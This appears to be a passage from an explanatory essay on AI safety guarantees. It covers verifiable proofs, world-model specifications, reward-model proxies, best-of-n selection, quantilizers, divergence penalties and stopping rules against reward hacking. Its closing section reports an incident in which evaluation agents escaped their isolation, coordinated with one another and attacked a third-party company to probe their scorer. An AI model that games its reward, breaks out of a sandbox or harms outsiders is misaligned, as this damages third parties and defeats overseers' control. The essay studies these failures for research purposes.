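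Amit and colleagues propose two ways to train such models. In transcript learning, the model imitates records of exchanges that ended in acceptance. Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback rewards the model for its own accepted exchanges, so it works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. They describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method behind the compression bound for Qwen3.5-4B, as an implementation of this second approach. They also prove that transcript learning reaches a chosen verifiability, but only under a condition similar to the loss being convex. Neural networks generally don't meet that condition, but soundness doesn't depend on the training.

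The approach needs a formally defined right answer and a verifier that does less work than it would take to solve the problem. Interactive proofs exist for a very large class of problems, namely every yes/no problem that a computer can solve using an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. But no verifier can be sound for a question like "Is this good advice for this customer?" until someone defines the question formally.

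### From answers to actions

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes guarantees for systems that act in the world. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system satisfies the specification if the world behaves as modelled. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with critical infrastructure, which already has to meet high safety standards, and argue that developers should have to show that their system is safe if it exceeds some level of risk or capability.

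Suppose an AI controls an insulin pump. The specification requires the patient's blood sugar to stay at or above 70 milligrams per decilitre, and according to the world model, each unit of insulin lowers it by 30 to 60. If the level is 150 and the network proposes two units, the verifier rejects the dose because the level could fall to 30. If the network proposes one unit, the lowest possible level is 90, so the pump may deliver it. Neither check depends on why the network chose that amount.

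Critics, including Dickson (2024), object that nobody has an adequate model of the world or a complete specification. Both problems arise even in the pump example. After hard exercise, one unit might lower the patient's blood sugar by 100, and the approved dose would bring it down to 50. The proof would still be correct, but only for a patient who hadn't exercised. The specification is incomplete too, since a pump that never delivers insulin satisfies it. For an assistant that gives advice to millions of people, the world model would have to predict what they do with the advice, and the specification would have to define harm.

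The accuracy of the world model also limits how small a risk anyone can certify. As with a distribution shift, the true probability of harm can exceed the modelled one by up to the total variation distance between model and world. If that distance is one percentage point, a proof that harm has a one-in-a-million probability under the model guarantees only that the true probability is at most slightly above 1%.

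Dalrymple and colleagues argue that research of this kind could plausibly produce satisfactory guarantees at a feasible cost, and that the resulting systems could compete with AI that has no guarantees. The most natural answer to the objection about world models is to use a conservative model instead of an exact one. If the pump's model used a drop of 30 to 100 per unit, the proof would also hold after exercise. But the verifier would then reject even the single unit and allow at most 0.8. That may be acceptable for a pump. In a less predictable environment, a range wide enough to contain the truth may leave no useful action that the verifier can approve. The proposal therefore looks much more promising for narrow physical systems than for a general assistant.

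Software suits this approach even better, because a programming language can have an exact mathematical definition, which leaves far less for the world model to omit. According to Donaldson, the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) issued a call in May 2026 for AI-assisted proofs in cybersecurity. The funded teams are to build security-critical components that are ready for real use, with machine-checked proofs of their main properties.

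One of these projects is Keystone, which Donaldson and his collaborators at Imperial College London and EPFL began only recently. They want to verify the software that runs language models for many customers at once, where a fault could cut off the service or expose one customer's data to another. The specification is unusually clear because a transformer's next-token calculation is an exact function of its weights and the preceding text. They have to prove that a fast server still computes that function despite its shortcuts for saving memory and time. The proof would guarantee that the pharmacy's customers receive what the network computes, but not that the network's advice about their medicines is right.

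## When the objective trained for is only a proxy

Nobody has a formal definition of good medical advice, so a company that wants its model to give good advice usually trains it on a learned substitute. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge sample answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their judgements, and further training makes the language model give answers that the reward model predicts people will judge better. The reward model is a proxy, a measurable objective used in place of the intended one. Even if the reward model's predictions are almost always right, the language model trained on them can give terrible advice.

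### Low average error, high regret

A policy assigns a probability to each possible action, which here is an answer. Its regret is how far its expected true reward falls below that of the best policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2024) shows that a reward model with low expected error can still yield a policy with high regret.

| Answer | Share of the rated answers | True reward | Predicted reward |
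|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 60% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Referral to a doctor | 39.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| False reassurance | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |

The reward model is wrong about one answer in 1,000, so its expected error is 0.001. But a policy that maximises the predicted reward always gives false reassurance. Its regret is 0.9, and it does far worse than picking a rated answer at random, which earns 0.74 on average. If only one rated answer in a billion were false reassurance, the expected error would be 10⁻⁹ and the regret would still be 0.9. Any expected error above zero, however small, allows regret this high for some distribution of rated answers.

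For a given distribution, however, a low enough error does limit the regret. Let D(a) be the share of answer a among the rated ones, e(a) the size of the reward model's error on it, and ε the expected error. The policy picks an answer â whose predicted reward is at least as high as that of the best answer a\*. Therefore

$$R(a^*)-R(\hat a)\;\le\; e(a^*)+e(\hat a)\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{\min_a D(a)}$$

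The second step holds because these two answers alone contribute D(a\*)e(a\*) + D(â)e(â) to ε. In the example the smallest share is 0.1%, so an expected error below 0.00005 would guarantee a regret below 0.05. This condition is unusable for a language model, because a 500-token answer can easily have a probability of 10⁻²³, and no test can show that an expected error is lower than that. Rated answers that cover a\* and â well would be enough, but nobody knows before training which answer the policy will prefer.

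Skalse and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their two main theorems. If the policy's probabilities can vary freely, even within a small range, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or be trivial, giving all of them the same score. With three answers, the reason is geometric. Each reward increases fastest in one direction in the space of probabilities, and unless the two directions coincide, some step raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. For a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy does exist under a mild condition, but gradient descent changes probabilities continuously, so it isn't limited to such a list.

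### Choosing the best of n answers

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n. The existing model, called the base policy, writes n answers, and the system releases the one with the highest predicted reward. The averages below assume that the base policy gives the three answers in the proportions above.

| n | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
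| 100 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.33 |

A few extra draws help, because correct advice is chosen over a referral. With more draws, it becomes increasingly likely that one of them is false reassurance, which is always chosen when it appears. From n = 197 onward, the result is worse than releasing a single random answer. The predicted reward rises throughout, so it doesn't reveal the problem.

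*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) describes the same divergence in general terms. On the proxy, the chosen answer beats a fresh answer from the base policy with probability n/(n + 1), which is 99% for n = 99. But the regret can grow like ε√n, apart from logarithmic factors, where ε here is the root-mean-square error of the reward model. In the example ε is 0.032, so ε√n reaches 1 at n = 1,000. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that if the base policy produces good answers often enough and n is well chosen, the regret is at most of order ε^(2/3), and that best-of-n cannot guarantee anything better. For ε = 0.01 that is about 0.05, constants aside.

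### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Whatever the reward model, best-of-n can't make any answer more than n times as likely as before, because one of the n draws has to produce it. Quantilizers rely on a limit of this kind. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced them as the work of MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. She was concerned about agents that maximise an incomplete objective, such as making money on the stock market without regard to whether this causes a crash.

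A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution γ over behaviours, for example what careful human traders do. It ranks the behaviours by the proxy and samples from the best fraction q, in proportion to their original probabilities. A behaviour b in the top fraction gets probability γ(b)/q, and all others get zero, so nothing becomes more than 1/q times as likely. As with a limited distribution shift, the expected value of any cost c that is never negative can then grow by at most the same factor:

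$$\mathbb{E}_{quantilizer}[c]\;\le\;\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]$$

With q = 0.01, an event with a probability of one in a million under the trusted distribution γ stays at or below one in ten thousand. This bound holds however wrong the proxy is. The developer doesn't have to specify the cost and needs only a reason to believe that it is low under γ.

The same factor limits the benefits. If the trusted traders have a brilliant idea once in a million attempts, the quantilizer produces one at most once in ten thousand. The factor also depends on what counts as one behaviour. It is 100 if the quantilizer samples a whole plan of ten decisions, but if it selects separately at each decision, the factors multiply to 100¹⁰, as they did for the imitator that asks a demonstrator for help.

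### What a KL penalty allows

RLHF usually limits the change in a different way. Training maximises the reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy π from the base policy π₀, which is the average of ln(π/π₀) over the new policy's own answers. Developers often adjust β to keep the divergence near a target. Suppose the target is 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). To raise the probability of an event from p to a, a policy needs a divergence of at least

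$$a\ln\frac{a}{p}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-p}$$

For p = 10⁻⁶ and a = 0.76, the first term is 0.76 × 13.54 = 10.29 and the second is 0.24 × (−1.43) = −0.34, for a total of 9.95. For a = 0.77, the total is 10.10. A divergence of 10 nats therefore allows the one-in-a-million event to reach a probability of about 76%. Keeping that probability below one in ten thousand would require a limit below 0.0004 nats.

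The KL divergence averages the logarithm of π/π₀, so even an enormous increase in an event's probability can add little to it. The chi-squared divergence is the average of π/π₀ itself, minus 1, so it penalises large increases much more. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a chi-squared divergence of 99 and a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats. The table shows how probable the event could become if a policy had to stay within only one of these two values.

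| Limit on the policy | Highest probability of a one-in-a-million event |
|---|---|
| No behaviour more than 100 times as likely | 0.01% |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 99 | 1% |
| KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats | 38% |
| KL divergence of at most 10 nats | 76% |

These are worst cases over all policies within each limit, but training with a penalty favours some of those policies over others. The policy that maximises reward minus β times KL multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(U/β), where U is the answer's proxy reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If U always lies between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, no answer can become more than e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely. The probability of the event would then stay below 2.2% if training reaches the optimum.

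### Heavy-tailed errors

Without a limit on the reward, the result depends on how often extreme errors occur. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".) They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

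Suppose X exceeds t with probability 1/t². Errors above a million then have probability 10⁻¹² and average two million. A policy that raises their probability to one in ten thousand and otherwise behaves as before adds about 200 to the average proxy reward, with a KL divergence of less than 0.002 nats. If X instead followed a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the same divergence could raise its average by at most 0.06. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the true utility is light-tailed, it ends up no higher than the base policy's. They don't show that training finds these policies, and they expect that training will more often increase the divergence.

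They also prove a positive result. If X and V are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true utility without limit. Independence matters because the factor e^(U/β) splits into e^(V/β) and e^(X/β). If V and X are unrelated, the first factor favours good answers just as it would if the proxy had no errors. (The tails must also be light enough for the average of e^(U/β) to be finite.)

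Light tails alone don't guarantee that selecting for ever higher proxy scores will keep improving the true utility, V. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, V is normal with standard deviation 1. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so the proxy is right on average at every level of quality. But a very high score is much more likely to come from a mediocre answer with a large error than from an excellent answer. The paper gives the limit of V as 0. The limit is actually 1, because of the answers with errors, those with V close to 1 need the smallest error to reach a high score, but the improvement is still bounded.

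To test whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. The scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring one in 1% of answers would take a divergence of 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. This is mildly reassuring about one reward model, though a stronger search might find worse texts. They also note that other researchers had seen true quality fall when training optimized too hard against small reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality are not independent in practice, in which case the positive result doesn't apply.

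### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) makes a weaker assumption, requiring only that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r above zero over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. In one of its simulations, a few self-driving cars are meant to shorten everyone's commute, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary human driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But cars trained on speed alone blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moved freely while everyone else waited.

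Let ΔR̃ and ΔR be the changes in average proxy and true reward from the base policy to the new one, and let σ denote a standard deviation under the base policy. Then

$$\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{\Delta\tilde R}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

To prove this, we measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder Z, which has mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the new policy can't raise the average of Z by more than the square root of its chi-squared divergence from the base policy. Z can therefore add at most √(1 − r²) times that square root to the proxy's average, and any further gain must come from the true reward.

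The correlation in the three-answer example is 0.99, but the policy that always gives false reassurance has a chi-squared divergence of 999, so the bound allows the true reward to fall by up to 0.75. It falls by 0.74. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 gives correct advice 99.8% of the time and has a divergence of only 0.66. The bound guarantees that its true reward rises by at least 0.14, and it rises by 0.16.

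The divergence has to cover the situations a policy gets into as well as its actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the price of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions, but blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, comparing only the actions gives the same divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments. The figures are median true rewards, where higher is better, and are comparable only within a row.

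| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes treatment | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse caused by training on the proxy alone. The advantage of chi-squared is large for diabetes treatment and the robot, but for the chatbot it is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. The table also overstates how well every penalty would work in practice, because it uses the strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer could not measure. For the chatbot, the "true" reward was a larger reward model, and Laidlaw and colleagues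 found that training could exploit it too. A separate network estimated the divergence on situations and actions, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to these runs.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the policy against the worst true reward consistent with the assumed correlation. It reports higher and steadier true rewards than Laidlaw and colleagues' method over a wide range of correlations.

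### Can anyone know when to stop?

Maier and colleagues claim that developers cannot tell beforehand at what point further optimisation will become harmful. They rely on work by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka, who studied how proxy and goal are related among the models with the highest proxy scores. If the goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy between the two, optimisation remains useful. As the discrepancy's tail gets heavier in comparison, optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. Maier and colleagues argue that developers can't know how heavy either tail is, because they can't write the goal down. They consider the harmful case a plausible default, since a general-purpose model can deviate from the goal in many ways that the proxy doesn't measure.

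The three-answer example supports the claim about location. Best-of-n becomes worse than a single answer at n = 197 if false reassurance makes up 0.1% of the base policy's answers, and at about n = 196,000 if it makes up one in a million. With a handful of draws, the two cases look the same.

But a developer can choose a safe stopping point without knowing where the harm begins. Suppose pharmacists read 3,000 random answers from the base policy and find none harmful. The rule of three then gives 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of its answers are harmful, and therefore at most 1% under best-of-10. The pharmacists only have to recognise harmful answers, which is much easier than defining harm in a formula. So Maier and colleagues go too far if they infer from the lack of a formula that nothing useful can be known about the discrepancy.

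*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that a stopping rule can keep training from lowering the true reward. It treats reward functions as vectors and assumes that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Any training step less than 90° − θ away from the proxy must raise the true reward, so training can safely continue until the steps reach that limit. For θ = 30°, the limit is 60°. Stopping there may forgo some true reward, since further training would still have increased most of the reward functions within θ of the proxy.

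None of these results requires knowing the breaking point, but each requires knowing something else. The quantilizer bound requires the expected cost of the trusted policy. The chi-squared bound requires the correlation on the base policy's behaviour, which the pharmacy could estimate by having experts rate a sample of answers. The stopping rule requires the angle θ, which is harder to estimate because it also depends on behaviour that the base policy never shows. The positive theorem of Kwa and colleagues requires independence and light tails, and a sample of ordinary answers reveals little about tails.

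Maier and colleagues' claim is strongest where no trusted policy exists. During pretraining there is no such policy to stay close to, and a developer who wants a model to do what no trusted policy can do has to accept large probability ratios. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a bound for policies at any distance from the base, but it assumes a known limit on the proxy's error at each distance, and it describes finding that limit for a real evaluator as a separate empirical problem. Maier and colleagues recommend stopping early with a safety margin, or restricting what the model can represent. Capping how far a model may move from a tested base policy would be one way to stop early.

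### Agents that worked on the scorer

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a given weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The score was a proxy for skill at exploiting weaknesses, and some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

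METR concludes that the agents' attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the scorer worked, rather than at stealing answer keys. The agents already knew how to produce the correct flags, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained them in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) classes the behaviour as reward hacking and puts more weight on attempts to look up solutions. It also describes agents that continued the attack days after finding the right flag because they expected this check. OpenAI's version of the scorer contained no such check, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

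The score did not account for harm to the third party. A quantilizer's guarantee would cover this kind of harm, but only relative to a policy that people have reason to trust on the same tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved any of a group of 198 tasks, out of 898 in total, and this group made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. Good behaviour on solvable tasks would have been weak evidence of good behaviour on these. The model that drove the attack was not a good candidate for a trusted policy either. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had reinforced these attempts.

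The guarantee would also weaken as the number of agents grows. If any behaviour of a single agent can become up to 100 times as likely, a joint behaviour of two agents can become up to 10,000 times as likely. For 700 agents the factor is 10¹⁴⁰⁰, so a useful limit would have to treat the whole group's behaviour as a single sample.
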